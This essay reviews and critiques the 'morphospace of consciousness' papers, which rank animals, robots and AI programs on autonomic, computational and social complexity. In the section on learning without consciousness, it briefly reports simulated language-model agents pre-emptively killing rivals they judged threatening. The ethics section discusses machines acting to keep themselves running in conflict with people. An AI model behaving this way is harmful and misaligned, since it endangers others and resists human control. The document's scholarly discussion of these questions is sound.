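# The morphospace of consciousness: the papers by Arsiwalla, Moulin-Frier, Verschure and colleagues

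## The papers and the three axes they propose

The morphospace of consciousness is a space in which Xerxes Arsiwalla, Clément Moulin-Frier, Paul Verschure and several colleagues compare animals, robots and AI programs. Its three axes are autonomic, computational and social complexity. The researchers use the space to describe what known conscious creatures have in common and to ask what other kinds of conscious system might exist.

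### The laboratory and its papers

The work began at SPECS (Synthetic Perceptive, Emotive and Cognitive Systems), a laboratory that Verschure ran at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. In 2016 it had about 25 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, including psychologists, engineers and biologists, according to ICREA's *Paul Verschure* (ICREA is the Catalan research institution where he held a professorship). ICREA describes his aim as a unified theory of mind and brain that relied on "synthetic methods", which roughly means testing a theory of what a mind needs by building those parts into a robot and watching how it behaves. People who work this way get used to discussing robots and animals in the same terms, as the morphospace papers do throughout.

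The European Research Council paid for the early versions through a project named CDAC, for Conscious Distributed Adaptive Control. (Distributed Adaptive Control is Verschure's theory of mind and brain, and also the robot architecture that SPECS built on it.) IBEC, the Barcelona bioengineering institute that later housed SPECS, dates the project to 2014–2020, and CORDIS, the European Commission's register of research projects, puts the EU contribution at 2,469,268 euros. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the project started from the puzzle that a conscious agent experiences one coherent scene, but the experience lags behind the agent's actions and does not necessarily cause them, so perhaps consciousness evolved without having a function. CDAC aimed to show that consciousness does have a function in adaptive behaviour. The plan, according to CORDIS, combined computer models of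 a conscious architecture with tests on a humanoid robot and on stroke patients. The papers argue that consciousness is useful to its owner, but the grant already included this idea, so they did not start from a neutral position.

Moulin-Frier was a postdoctoral researcher at SPECS from January 2015 to October 2017, supervised by Verschure. Moulin-Frier's curriculum vitae (2020) gives these dates and lists CDAC as one of three projects that funded the post. The research there was on cognitive architectures for robots and the emergence of social behaviour. It followed naturally from a doctorate at Grenoble on how populations of speaking agents come to share a communication system.

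The main ideas appear separately in two short conference papers from 2016. In one, Arsiwalla, Ivan Herreros and Verschure divided consciousness into three categories according to what embodies it (biological agents, artificial agents or collectives) and looked for machine counterparts to the measures doctors use on patients in a coma or a vegetative state. In the other, the group, this time including Moulin-Frier, described consciousness as a process that predicts what other agents intend and that arose because agents had to cooperate and compete.

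The full-length paper, *The Morphospace of Consciousness*, was posted to the preprint server arXiv on 31 May 2017. It had five authors, all at SPECS: Arsiwalla, Moulin-Frier, Herreros, Martí Sánchez-Fibla and Verschure. A second version followed on 8 June. The third, dated 24 November 2018, added Ricard Solé, a specialist in complex systems at the same university who was thanked for correspondence in the first version. By then, Moulin-Frier had left for Cogitai, an American AI company.

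*The Morphospace of Consciousness* (Arsiwalla, Solé and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest version of the argument. The journal *NeuroSci* published it on 27 March 2023 as a perspective article, which argues from existing work and reports no new data. Moulin-Frier, by then at Inria (the French computer-science institute) in Bordeaux, is the third of six authors. Arsiwalla comes first on every version, but the order of names does not show who had which idea, so it is safest to treat the proposal as the group's.

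The claims and terms changed slightly between versions. By the 2018 revision of *The Morphospace of Consciousness*, the three categories of 2016 had become four types of consciousness, with simulated agents added. The 2018 abstract says the authors "identify" these types, while the 2023 abstract says only that the space "suggests the possibility" of types other than the biological one. The name of the first axis also changed from autonomous to autonomic complexity, though the old name remains in a few places in the journal article.

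### What a morphospace is

The idea of a morphospace comes from comparative anatomy and palaeobiology. *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, a 2022 article by Solé and Luís Seoane, traces it to work on the shapes of shells. A few numbers can describe a coiled shell, such as how fast the tube widens with each turn. Varying those numbers systematically produces every shell that the description allows, including many that no animal has ever grown. Biologists call the resulting space of shapes a theoretical morphospace. Real shells fill some regions of it and leave others empty, and biologists then have to explain the empty ones. Perhaps such a shell would break, or perhaps evolution had no route to it from the shells that already existed.

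The morphospace of consciousness is looser than the one for shells, as Arsiwalla and colleagues acknowledge. They note that a morphospace can be based on measurements, statistical clustering or a "qualitative relation-based approach", and that theirs uses the last of these. Such a space can show that one system ranks higher than another on a given axis, but the distances between points mean little. Empty regions are also less informative than they are for shells. The description of shells can generate a missing form, so one can look at it and work out what is wrong with it, whereas the morphospace of consciousness doesn't specify how to construct a system that would fill an empty region.

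### From hospital patients to machines

The first two axes, wakefulness and awareness, come from clinical neurology, where doctors use them to rate patients with severe brain injuries. Wakefulness, or arousal, is the state of being awake, which depends on the brainstem and associated systems. When a patient cannot report anything, doctors can estimate wakefulness from metabolic markers such as the brain's glucose uptake, measured with PET. Awareness covers the cognitive functions that make complex behaviour possible. Doctors test for it with behavioural tasks and recordings of brain activity (fMRI or EEG), and its signatures lie in the communication between the cortex and the thalamus.

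Plotting awareness against wakefulness distinguishes the familiar conditions. Both are high in normal waking life and low in deep sleep. Coma also belongs near the bottom of both scales, since nobody can rouse the patient. In healthy people, awareness and wakefulness rise and fall nearly together, but injury can separate them. A patient in a vegetative state has open eyes and a cycle of sleeping and waking but shows no sign of awareness. A patient in a minimally conscious state shows limited, intermittent purposeful behaviour. After a seizure, awareness may drop temporarily.

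Arsiwalla and colleagues extend the clinical scales of wakefulness and awareness to machines by identifying the processes behind each and looking for processes of the same type in other systems. They argue that wakefulness results from homeostasis, the mechanisms by which an organism keeps its internal conditions within safe limits and so stays alive. Awareness has to do with estimating and predicting the state of the world and choosing the best action in response. Self-maintenance therefore gives the autonomic axis, and prediction and problem-solving give the computational axis. They say only that this "might be" one way to extend the scales, and they concede that comparing such measures between organisms and artificial systems is not straightforward, because the materials and benchmarks are completely different.

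A scale for sorting human patients does not carry over literally to machines, which have no metabolism. The counterpart of glucose uptake would be something like a server's electricity consumption, and nobody supposes that a server running at full load is wide awake. Arsiwalla and colleagues avoid this comparison by moving from the reading to the process behind it, but that move has greater drawbacks than they acknowledge.

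One problem is that the new axis, autonomic complexity, no longer tracks the old scale of wakefulness even in people. Wakefulness is a state that changes over the course of each day, whereas autonomic complexity is a feature of how a system is organised. Someone in deep sleep scores low on wakefulness, but their heart rate, breathing and temperature remain under elaborate control, so it's hard to see why their autonomic complexity should fall by much. The clinical plot compares conditions within one species, while the morphospace gives each species a single position. I doubt that the clinical plot provides much evidence for the morphospace, though it can provide some of the vocabulary.

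A second difficulty is calibration. Doctors trust brain recordings as signs of awareness because they have checked them against people who can say what they experience. This matters most in locked-in syndrome, where patients are typically awake and aware but almost entirely paralysed, so recordings can correct the misleading impression their behaviour gives. There is no comparable check for machines. A high score on the computational axis shows that a machine integrates a lot of information, but we would still need to find out whether that integration has anything to do with awareness in a machine.

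The authors draw a partial answer from the history of flight. Early aviators studied birds and insects, but the Wright brothers succeeded by applying the general laws of aerodynamics in a machine that did not copy a bird. Consciousness might likewise have general principles that biology embodies in only one way. But anyone watching could tell whether the Wrights' machine had left the ground, even without a theory of flight. Consciousness has no such independent sign, so the analogy supports looking for general principles but does not help in recognising them.

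Arsiwalla and colleagues point out that in every known organism, biochemical arousal supports the hardware that cognition needs. Machines can lack this link. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had great skill at one game but no wakefulness mechanism coupled to it, and depended on engineers and a power supply to keep it going. They treat this as a lack in the machine and expect that a future synthesis of artificial life with AI could supply what is missing. This is reasonable if consciousness requires self-maintenance. If arousal is merely how animals happen to power their brains, AlphaGo lacked nothing relevant here. The clinical data cannot settle which view is right, since every patient is an organism. The clinical scales are still a sensible basis for choosing two axes, but the axes don't carry the diagnostic meaning that the scales have in a hospital.

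### The three axes

The third axis has a different origin, in an argument that consciousness evolved to help agents deal with other agents. The 2023 article sets the three kinds of complexity side by side:

| | Autonomic complexity | Computational complexity | Social complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | Sensors, actuators | Neurons, transistors | Individual agents |
| Systems made of them | Prokaryotes, autonomic nervous system, bots | Cognitive systems, brains, microprocessors | Populations of agents, social organisations |
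| Emergent phenomena | Self-regulated behaviour in real time | Problem-solving capabilities | Signalling conventions, language, social norms, arts, science, culture |

Autonomic complexity is the complexity of the processes that let a system act autonomously in its environment. In a bacterium, these are reactive behaviours such as chemotaxis (swimming towards or away from a chemical) and responses to heat, toxins or mechanical damage. They all depend on coordinated signalling within the cell. In an animal, the processes are the arousal mechanisms of the nervous system. In a robot, they are the homeostatic mechanisms that drive its reactive behaviour, such as a loop that returns it to its charger when the battery runs low.

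In these papers, computational complexity is an agent's ability to integrate information over space and time across computational or cognitive tasks. Computer scientists use the same term for the time or memory needed to solve a problem. A system that can plan, draw inferences and recognise objects, and can combine these abilities, ranks higher on this axis than one that does a single task superbly.

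The task a mechanism performs determines which of these two axes it belongs to, regardless of its material. Arsiwalla and colleagues assign autonomous control loops to the first axis and computational and inferential mechanisms to the second. The robot's charging loop can therefore run on the same chip as its route planner and still count as autonomic. The table obscures this somewhat because it lists neurons and transistors as building blocks of computational complexity only, although an animal's arousal system also consists of neurons. The border between the axes is not always clear. If the robot predicts that it will need power in an hour and sets off early, it is both maintaining itself and making an inference, and the definitions give no rule for dividing this behavior between the axes.

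Social complexity is the information that a population generates as a whole through its members' interactions, beyond the sum of what the members generate individually. It is a property of the population, so an individual's position on this axis comes from its species, or more exactly from the population within which it has been interacting. Arsiwalla and colleagues distinguish social complexity from group consciousness, the idea that a group might itself be conscious. Social complexity describes the environment that other agents create, which puts selection pressure on each agent.

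This is odd, because two of a point's coordinates in the morphospace describe the agent, while the third describes the population it belongs to. All humans get the same social score, however much or little they interact with others. The article is also inconsistent, since shortly before the formal definition it introduces social complexity as a measure of "an agent's social intelligence", which would be a property of the individual. The difference matters especially for machines. If a very simple robot were placed in a richly interacting population, the formal definition would count that richness towards the robot's position, however little use the robot made of it, whereas a measure of the robot's own social intelligence would not.

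In their discussion, the authors roughly equate the computational axis with the brain, the autonomic axis with the body and the social axis with the environment. This helps in remembering the axes, although the first two differ by task.

### What the authors do not claim

Arsiwalla and colleagues call their approach phenomenological, by which they mean that it deals with the aspects of consciousness that one can describe objectively, from outside. In philosophy, the word usually refers to experience as the subject lives it. They say they are not proposing a new theory of consciousness, and they don't try to answer what the philosopher David Chalmers named the hard problem, the question of how and why first-person experience arises.

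Their tests for consciousness are therefore functional, based on what a system can do. They say that no objective test can show whether a possible synthetic consciousness has first-person experience, and that the same holds for many animals. They even accept that such systems might as well be called a form of synthetic general intelligence. The authors also leave open whether an agent must pass a threshold of each complexity to be conscious to any degree. Animals that people generally take to be conscious have high values on all three axes, and from this the authors infer "necessary, if not sufficient" conditions for biological consciousness. Even this goes too far, because a trait can be common to every known case without being necessary, and they chose these traits with those cases in view.

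Arsiwalla, Moulin-Frier, Verschure and colleagues conclude that biological consciousness depends on at least three closely intertwined kinds of process, and that any theory must explain how its favoured mechanism gives rise to all three. In their view, integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the information a system generates as a whole beyond that of its parts, does little to explain autonomic or social processes. A defender of that theory could reply that self-regulation and social life are among the circumstances in which consciousness evolved, and that a theory of what consciousness is need not explain them. To counter that reply, Arsiwalla and colleagues need a reason to think that social life in particular is part of the explanation. The clinical scales cannot provide one, because they rate one patient at a time.

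## The argument for a social axis

Arsiwalla, Moulin-Frier, Verschure and colleagues base the social axis on the claim that social life selected for the mechanisms of consciousness. They argue that an agent living among others has to answer six practical questions, the hardest of which concerns the other agents, because their mental states are hidden. Learning from past behaviour works when there are few other agents but becomes infeasible when there are many. The agent can instead model its own intentions and those of the others, which the mechanisms of consciousness make possible.

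### The six questions

The group calls the six questions the H5W problem, after how, why, what, where, when and who. Suppose a crow sees a scrap of fish on a quay while another crow stands nearby. The first crow has to work out *how* to move to get the fish into its beak. *Why* concerns its needs and goals, and here its hunger outweighs its fear. *What* covers the objects and their uses, such as a fish light enough to carry and a crate beside it solid enough to land on. *Where* covers the positions of the fish, the crate and the crow itself. *When* concerns timing, since the next wave may wash the fish away. *Who* concerns the other crow, which may be about to take the fish, may be waiting to rob whoever does, or may not have noticed it.

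In *The Morphospace of Consciousness*, Arsiwalla and colleagues say that an agent can manage simple goal-directed behaviour without answering the question "who?" Once it cooperates or competes with others, it needs an answer, but it has only indirect evidence such as posture, position and calls. It must pick out the relevant cues from everything it senses, and afterwards work out which of them to credit for a success or blame for a failure. When a crow watches another crow, the other crow, unlike a wave, is also watching and will react to what the first one does.

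The group adopts an earlier proposal that links consciousness to a "transient and autonomous memory" of the agent's interactions with its surroundings. This memory is a short-lived internal simulation of the scene, including the intentions of others and the norms their actions convey. On this view, consciousness is a solution to the problem of acting in a world full of other agents.

### From a few neighbours to a crowd

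A crow that meets the same neighbour every morning can simply learn that its neighbour steals. Arsiwalla and colleagues give two examples of such learning from research on artificial agents and games, neither of which requires insight into another mind. Robots can come to share names for the things they see by repeatedly pointing at them and talking about them. In the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969, a sender and a receiver start with meaningless signals, which acquire meaning as successful strategies spread.

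The group argues that these methods often do badly when the number of players grows sharply, because evaluating all the possible rewards and punishments takes more memory and processing than an agent has. For example, if each of a crow's neighbours is either hostile or friendly at a given moment, three neighbours have 2³ = 8 possible combinations of moods, but twenty have 2²⁰, which is more than a million. A crow that had to learn the right response to each combination separately would not encounter most of them in its lifetime. But if it can tell what each neighbour wants, it can work out a response to a combination it has never seen. Arsiwalla and colleagues add that successful strategies presumably became part of anatomy as emotional responses, so that an animal can flee or fight without a long calculation.

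The group developed this argument over several papers. In the second of their two 2016 conference papers, they approached consciousness through control theory, the study of how systems use feedback to stay on course. They discussed what control architecture an agent would need to perform the functions of consciousness. The prediction process they described covered both the agent's own intentions and those of others.

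In 2017, Arsiwalla, Herreros, Moulin-Frier and Verschure turned this into a claim about games by extending the Lotka–Volterra equations to many agents that cooperate and compete. Ecologists use these equations to describe how interacting populations, such as foxes and rabbits, rise and fall. The paper argued that agents in small populations can improve their fitness with supervised learning from behavioural feedback, while adaptive learning schemes work better in larger ones. When the network of interactions becomes complex enough and the others' states are hidden, they argued, all these schemes become infeasible, and consciousness becomes relevant as an alternative. The equations describe population sizes and growth rates, so they can illustrate how competition intensifies, but the link to consciousness needs a separate argument.

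The 2017 paper also proposed reading other minds by projecting oneself onto them. The crow would ask, in effect, what it would do in another crow's place. This could explain why modelling minds takes less work than learning from behaviour. The crow already has one working model of a crow, itself, and can reuse it for all twenty neighbours. The proposal also gives the self a function, which is hard to find in many accounts of consciousness.

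However, an agent can avoid the same learning without using itself as the template. It could use ordinary statistical learning to build a general model from all the crows it has met, then apply that model to crows it hasn't met. The million combinations are a problem only for a learner that treats each one as new. Statistical learning would probably also predict a cat better than self-projection would. An agent can even learn to model intentions statistically, although the group treats statistical learning and the modelling of intentions as rival strategies.

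In the 2018 version of *The Morphospace of Consciousness*, the group asked whether the emergence of consciousness might be a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If two species both became conscious, each would try to infer what the other was inferring about it, and their payoffs might settle at such an equilibrium. The group left this question for future work and suggested testing it with multi-agent simulations.

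### An experiment with two simulated robots

Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2020) ran a related experiment, reported in *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions*, in which pairs of simulated robots played a game called the Battle of the Exes. In the game's story, a former couple take their coffee break at the same time and want to avoid each other. There are two cafés, one with better coffee. If both go to the same café, neither benefits. They may settle into taking turns at the better café, or one of them may always go there.

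Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, had already run this game with people. Pairs who could change course during a round earned more and shared the rewards more fairly than pairs who had to commit at the start. When the stakes were high, they also settled into more stable patterns.

Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues built their robots on Distributed Adaptive Control, which divides cognition into several layers of control at different levels of abstraction. They used two of these layers. The lower one, the Reactive Layer, contains built-in reflexes that steer the robot towards rewards and away from the other robot. The upper one, the Adaptive Layer, learns from one round to the next. It registers only whether the last round ended in the high reward, the low reward or a tie, and then chooses to go for the high reward, go for the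 low one or leave the choice to the reflexes. If it picks a reward, it switches off the robot's attraction to the other one. An action becomes more likely next time if it turns out better than expected and less likely if it turns out worse.

The lesser reward was always worth 1 point. The better one was worth 2 when the stakes were low and 4 when they were high, and both robots got nothing if they tied. Each pair played 60 rounds at low stakes or 50 at high stakes. The article reports the sample size as both 50 agents and 50 pairs per condition, though the statistics fit 50 pairs.

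In real-time play, the robots collected 88% of the available reward at high stakes and 86% at low stakes, close to people's 84% and 85%. When the robots had to commit at the start of a round, they collected only 46% and 45%, compared with people's 69% and 70%. Both layers mattered, since at high stakes robots with only reflexes and robots with only learning each collected 46%, mostly because they kept ending up at the same café. The robots' habits were also much less predictable than people's. On a measure of how surprising each outcome was given the earlier ones, robots playing in real time at high stakes scored 1.09 and people 0.56.

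Freire and colleagues chose the model's parameters by searching for values that fitted the human data, which weakens the model's close match with people in real-time play as evidence. The comparison between complete and stripped-down robots is more informative, since it shows that reflexes can keep two learners out of each other's way while they form a convention.

The robots had no model of what their partner wanted. They took the other robot into account only as something to avoid and, indirectly, through the result of the last round. Freire and colleagues conclude that this type of coordination needs no advanced social reasoning, though they think more complex situations might. This is compatible with the argument for a social axis, which already allows that simple learning is enough for two players. But it means that a social convention alone is not evidence of consciousness in those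 who follow it. Freire and colleagues left testing the consciousness hypothesis to a later set-up, in which agents would compete for scarce resources.

Conventions among living players do not obviously depend on a fuller understanding of the situation either. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, Mohan and Biro (2026) had pairs of people play a colour-matching game that other researchers had used with captive baboons. The people formed simple conventions, as the baboons had, but they took longer to do so when given more information about the game or about their partner's screen.

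### Solitary octopuses and crowded ants

Octopuses are an awkward case for the group's argument because they live mostly alone, yet are among the strongest candidates for consciousness outside the vertebrates. Arsiwalla and colleagues say that cephalopods, which include octopuses, have been very useful in the search for animal consciousness. Other researchers include cephalopods on grounds that have little to do with social life. *The Evolutionary Functions of Consciousness* (Fitch, Allen and Roskies, 2025) describes the work of Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg, who take a very flexible form of associative learning as a marker of basic consciousness and find it in all vertebrates, some arthropods and cephalopods.

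The group could fairly reply that an octopus faces the "who" question even without companions, because it has to deal with crabs that want to escape and seals that want to eat it. But their definition of social complexity counts only interactions within an agent's own species, so an octopus could face a hard "who" problem and still score low on the axis that the problem is supposed to justify. The reply also changes the reason for modelling intentions. The octopus would need to model a seal's intentions because a mistake made while learning by trial and error could kill it, not because it meets too many seals to keep track of.

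Ants live in enormous populations and cooperate in elaborate ways, so by this argument they should need to model each other's intentions. But the 2018 version of *The Morphospace of Consciousness* attributes the resilience of social insects to redundancy and distributed computation, with no individual mattering more than another. If so, a large population can sustain itself without every member modeling the others' intentions, and population size alone doesn't create a need for consciousness.

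The proposed date raises a further doubt. Arsiwalla and colleagues trace the origins of consciousness to the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, when early vertebrates acquired new senses and neural maps of the body. They say that these markers of sensory consciousness helped animals navigate complex social situations, but they give no evidence that Cambrian vertebrates had a complex social life. Finding food and spotting predators would explain the new senses just as well. Social life may have mattered more at a later stage. Neuroscience News reports on research that separates three forms of consciousness. In that account, basic arousal came first, as an alarm system, and reflexive self-awareness, which helps some animals plan and handle social situations, developed later. The group's argument is more convincing as an account of self-awareness than of why there is any consciousness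 at all.

### Learning without consciousness

The claim that learning fails in large populations depends partly on the algorithms used, and these have improved since 2017. In *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), populations of artificial learners played simple games. Naive learners just followed their own rewards, while opponent-aware learners took into account how their opponents would learn. One of the games was the Stag Hunt, in which everyone does best by cooperating but a player who doubts the others is safer alone. With one set of payoffs, the opponent-aware learners brought the entire population to cooperate once they made up more than 86% of it. With a more favourable set, the threshold fell to zero.

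This result supports one part of the group's argument and weakens another. Taking other agents' minds into account, or at least their learning, helped the population reach a better outcome. But the learners did this with an update rule, which nobody supposes is conscious. The games are far simpler than life among crows, though, so the result doesn't show that learning would work in every social group.

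Agents built on language models come closer to what the group had in mind. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), such agents competed to survive in an evolutionary simulation. When resources were scarce, selfish agents occasionally killed one another pre-emptively because they reasoned that the others were a threat. Agents with a universal concern for others did not see them as threats and avoided such attacks. In 2023, Arsiwalla and colleagues contrasted conscious animals with AI systems such as AlphaGo, which do not infer anyone's intentions, but that contrast no longer holds for AI in general. Language models may have acquired the ability to infer intentions from text that conscious people wrote, as a defender of the argument might say, but once acquired, it seems to work without consciousness, unless the models are conscious too.

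Arsiwalla and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. In the 2023 version of *The Morphospace of Consciousness*, they say that evolutionary game theory "does not hinge on consciousness", that social behaviour emerges without it in plenty of games, and that not all evolutionary games end in consciousness. They still claim that the mechanisms of consciousness give organisms flexible action and thought, and so a competitive advantage in complex social environments. This is more defensible than the 2017 claim that every other scheme eventually becomes infeasible, but it weakens the case for the social axis, because flexible action and thought would be an advantage in almost any difficult environment, even a non-social one.

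The argument also leaves a gap between the mechanisms of consciousness and experience itself. The crow needs to predict well what its rival will do, but the H5W problem gives no reason why making the prediction must feel like anything. The group can accept this, since their criteria are functional and they leave the hard problem aside. Their account then explains why certain abilities evolved but leaves open whether experience was necessary for them. Fitch and colleagues are more optimistic about closing the gap. They point out that natural selection acts only on what affects behaviour, so if experience has an adaptive function of its own, a creature without experience could not behave in exactly the same way. They admit that this might beg the question against philosophers who think a creature could conceivably behave the same without experience. The function still has to be found, and showing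 that mind-reading is useful does not show that experience contributes to it.

Fitch and colleagues also summarise a recent critique by Irina Mikhalevich, who sees three connected problems for evolutionary explanations of consciousness. A trait may be a by-product of something useful rather than an adaptation. Researchers have few agreed tests for which species are conscious. And it isn't clear how to divide consciousness into separate traits without using humans as the model. All three problems apply to the group's argument. Consciousness might be a by-product of the ability to represent other minds and add nothing to it. Without an agreed test, nobody can check whether species with more complex social lives are more conscious. And the group moves between vision, emotion and the modelling of intentions as if one evolutionary explanation covered them all.

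Several rival accounts exist, including two that don't require interaction with another animal. In one that Fitch and colleagues describe, an animal that is thirsty, hungry and in danger all at once uses pleasant and unpleasant feelings as a common scale for deciding what to do first. *From chemistry to cognition* (Stibel, 2026) likewise traces consciousness to an organism's need to settle competing demands on its own survival, with precursors older than nervous systems.

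Even people who agree that consciousness is social disagree about what it does. Bidner and Francois (2025) say that there is still no satisfactory account of its function. They offer a model in which consciousness spreads because it helps individuals secure desirable partners, although it adds nothing to what they produce. According to another article on Neuroscience News, consciousness is valuable because it lets people broadcast their ideas and feelings to others. In both accounts, individuals benefit from what others learn about them, whereas Arsiwalla and colleagues stress what individuals can learn about others.

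### Survival drives and regulation

The 2018 version of *The Morphospace of Consciousness* also has a short section on ethics. The group argues that raising a machine's performance along the computational axis will not make it conscious as long as it can't use those abilities to regulate or enhance its own survival drives. Once a machine can do that, they say, its dealings with people and the ecosystem become an urgent ethical responsibility. They think the best time to regulate the future impact of such machines is probably early in their design, and they compare this to bringing up a child. They also call for serious study of how complex social traits evolve, to understand the mix of cooperation and competition that people would face.

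The warning about survival drives rests much more on the autonomic axis than on the social one. Stibel reaches almost the same conclusion without the social argument, writing that artificial consciousness will require self-maintaining systems that settle competing demands under real constraints, and that more cognitive sophistication will not be enough. Someone who rejects the social argument can therefore still accept the group's warning. The group's case for early regulation doesn't depend on consciousness either, since a capable machine that acts to keep itself running could come into conflict with people whether or not it feels anything. The section on ethics does not discuss what people would owe to such a machine if it does feel something.

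## How organisms and machines are placed on the map

Arsiwalla and colleagues need a measure of complexity to rank a bee above or below AlphaGo on any of the three axes. They first proposed one formula for all the axes and later a list of candidate measures. In practice, they placed the systems by judgement, and some placements conflict with the measures.

### From one formula to a list of measures

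In the preprint of *The Morphospace of Consciousness*, the group defines complexity in the same way on every axis:

C = I(whole) − Σ I(parts)

I(whole) is the information a system's dynamics generate as a whole, and Σ I(parts) is the sum of the information its parts generate separately. The axes differ only in what counts as a part. On the social axis, the parts are individual agents.

The following example does not come from the papers. Two units each hold a 0 or a 1 and change at the same moment, and all four starting states are equally likely. I is the mutual information between one state and the next, meaning the number of bits that the present state provides about the next one. If each unit copies the other, the state of the pair completely determines its next state, so the whole carries 2 bits. A single unit's state provides no information about its own next state, which comes from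 the other unit, so the parts carry 0 bits and C = 2. If each unit copies itself instead, the units don't interact. The whole still carries 2 bits, but each unit now carries 1 bit about its own next state, so C = 2 − (1 + 1) = 0.

C can also be negative. Suppose the self-copying units always start in the same state as each other. The pair then has only two possible states and carries 1 bit, while each unit still carries 1 bit, so C = 1 − 2 = −1. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, warn that whole-minus-parts scores are lowered by redundancy, which is information that several parts share. Redundancy can push the score below zero even when the system also has synergy, which is information available only from several parts together.

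In the 2023 version of *The Morphospace of Consciousness*, the formula remains only as a description of one common type of measure. The group now lists several candidates for each axis:

| Axis | Candidate measures |
|---|---|
| Autonomic | Index of autonomous functioning, synergistic information, morphological computation |
| Computational | Integrated information (several versions), stochastic information, mutual and specific information, redundant and unique information, synergistic information, transfer entropy and information transfer |
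| Social | Collective intelligence factor, integrated information |

These candidates are very different. The index of autonomous functioning is a questionnaire about how far people feel in charge of their own actions. Morphological computation is the share of the work that a body's shape takes over from its controller, as when a springy leg absorbs a bump without any calculation. The collective intelligence factor reflects how well a group performs on a varied set of tasks. The questionnaire can't be used on a bacterium, and nobody knows how to convert bits of synergistic information into questionnaire scores. The list therefore offers ways to study particular systems, but no common scale for ranking all of them.

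### Integrated information and the placements

No system on the map has a measured value on all three axes. Arsiwalla and Verschure came closest to a measurement in earlier work, when they estimated integrated information for a model of the human brain's network of white-matter fibres and found that it generated more than a randomly rewired version did. That covers one system on one axis, and it doesn't compare the human brain with a bee or with AlphaGo. The group instead places systems on the map according to what they can do. Humans rank highest on the computational axis because they can plan, draw inferences and solve recursive problems, and highest on the social axis because their interactions have produced language, music and political systems. These are sensible reasons for a ranking, but the abstract's description of the morphospace as "based on information-theoretic measures" is misleading.

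Integrated information, or Φ (the information a system generates beyond that of its parts), can be used to check some of the placements, because the group proposes it as a generic measure of computational complexity for artificial systems. Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, found that Φ depends on the system's current state and is low when all the elements are silent or all are overactive, so a system has no single Φ to fix its place on a map. *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) notes that the computation needed to calculate Φ also grows exponentially with the number of units, which makes it impractical for large systems.

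Under integrated information theory, though, Φ can be known without calculation for one large class of systems. In a purely feedforward network, signals pass from each layer to the next and never return, and Tononi and Koch (2015) explain in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* why such a network has Φ = 0. Outside inputs alone determine the input layer, and the output layer has no effect on the rest of the network, so neither can belong to an integrated whole. With those two layers excluded, the same reasoning rules out the layers next to them, and so on until none is left. Tononi and Koch apply this to the deep networks that find faces or cats in images.

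The map places deep Q-networks, which learned to play Atari games, high on the computational axis, although each of their decisions comes from a feedforward pass. AlphaGo is a less clear case because it combines feedforward networks with a search procedure that uses their outputs repeatedly. But integrated information theory applies to the physical computer, not the program, and in a 2014 preprint of their article Tononi and Koch suspect that a digital computer would break up into many tiny systems with low Φ. If so, AlphaGo should also have low Φ.

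Even the group's original formula can give a different result from Φ. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014), which sets out the third version of the theory, includes an example with a light detector and an output that copies it. Nothing feeds back to the detector, so the two do not form an integrated whole, and Φ = 0. But if the light is on or off at random, the detector's state provides 1 bit about the output's next state, and neither part provides any information about its own next state, so C = 1.

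Performance does not determine a system's Φ. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* explains that engineers can always unfold a system with Φ above zero into one with Φ = 0 that behaves the same from outside. Winning at Go therefore cannot show that a program ranks high on an axis that Φ measures. The group could switch to another candidate measure, such as mutual information, on which a feedforward network can score high. But if they chose that measure only because it agrees with the map, the agreement wouldn't be evidence for the map.

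### The map and its empty regions

The human brain is the benchmark and occupies the corner with the highest value on every axis. Non-human primates and social insects rank below humans on the computational and social axes. Deep Q-networks, AlphaGo, Siri and Watson (IBM's question-answering system) cluster high on the computational axis and low on the autonomic and social axes. Their computational rank is still below that of humans because each works in a narrow range of domains. Protocells, which are simple artificial cells, react to chemicals and stress. They have some autonomic complexity but very little computational or social complexity.

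Robots that act in groups have moderate autonomic and social complexity and low computational complexity. They include Kilobots, a swarm of a thousand small robots that assemble themselves into shapes; Talking Heads, in which machines develop shared names for what they see; and a robot that lives among cockroaches and influences their collective choices. The cockroach robot's placement is puzzling because the researchers' definition of social complexity covers only interactions within a system's own kind, so its dealings with the insects should not count.

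Much of the space is empty. In the preprint, the group called its central zone "suspiciously vacant", and in both versions they treat the empty space as a pointer to new kinds of artificial system. Most artificial systems lie in the lower part of the cube, which they take as a sign that social context has played little part in the development of such systems so far. This is a fair comment on the systems they chose, but they did not sample systematically, so other examples might fill some of the gaps. The size of a gap also means little, since the positions are only rankings.

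### The eight corners

The 2023 article also reduces the map to the corners of a cube. Three digits label each corner, in the order autonomic, computational, social, with 1 for high and 0 for low.

| Corner | What the group places there |
|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | Nothing named |
| (1,0,0) | Present-day synthetic biology, which they do not consider conscious |
| (0,1,0) | Present-day AI, which they do not consider conscious |
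| (0,0,1) | Highly interactive reactive systems, which they do not consider conscious |
| (1,1,0) | Capable, autonomous agents without social drives |
| (1,0,1) | Some possible synthetic systems; group consciousness |
| (0,1,1) | The goal of research on artificial general intelligence; simulated consciousness |
| (1,1,1) | Humans |

Arsiwalla and colleagues say that evolution would disfavour agents at (1,1,0). But the mostly solitary octopus seems to lie close to that corner, and it has survived. Arsiwalla and colleagues expect to find new forms of conscious system at (1,0,1) and (0,1,1), and describe three.

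Engineered life or AI would have synthetic consciousness if it could solve the H5W problem among others of its kind. A system near (1,0,1) would behave like some living things, while one near (0,1,1) would resemble the general-purpose AI that researchers are trying to build.

Group consciousness would belong to a collective that acts as a single entity. Arsiwalla and colleagues compare such a collective to an organism, which may be conscious even though its cells are not. For example, a bee colony under attack by hornets briefly shows something like a survival drive of its own. Social complexity here refers to the colony's dealings with other colonies, not to the bees' dealings with each other. The researchers place such collectives near (1,0,1).

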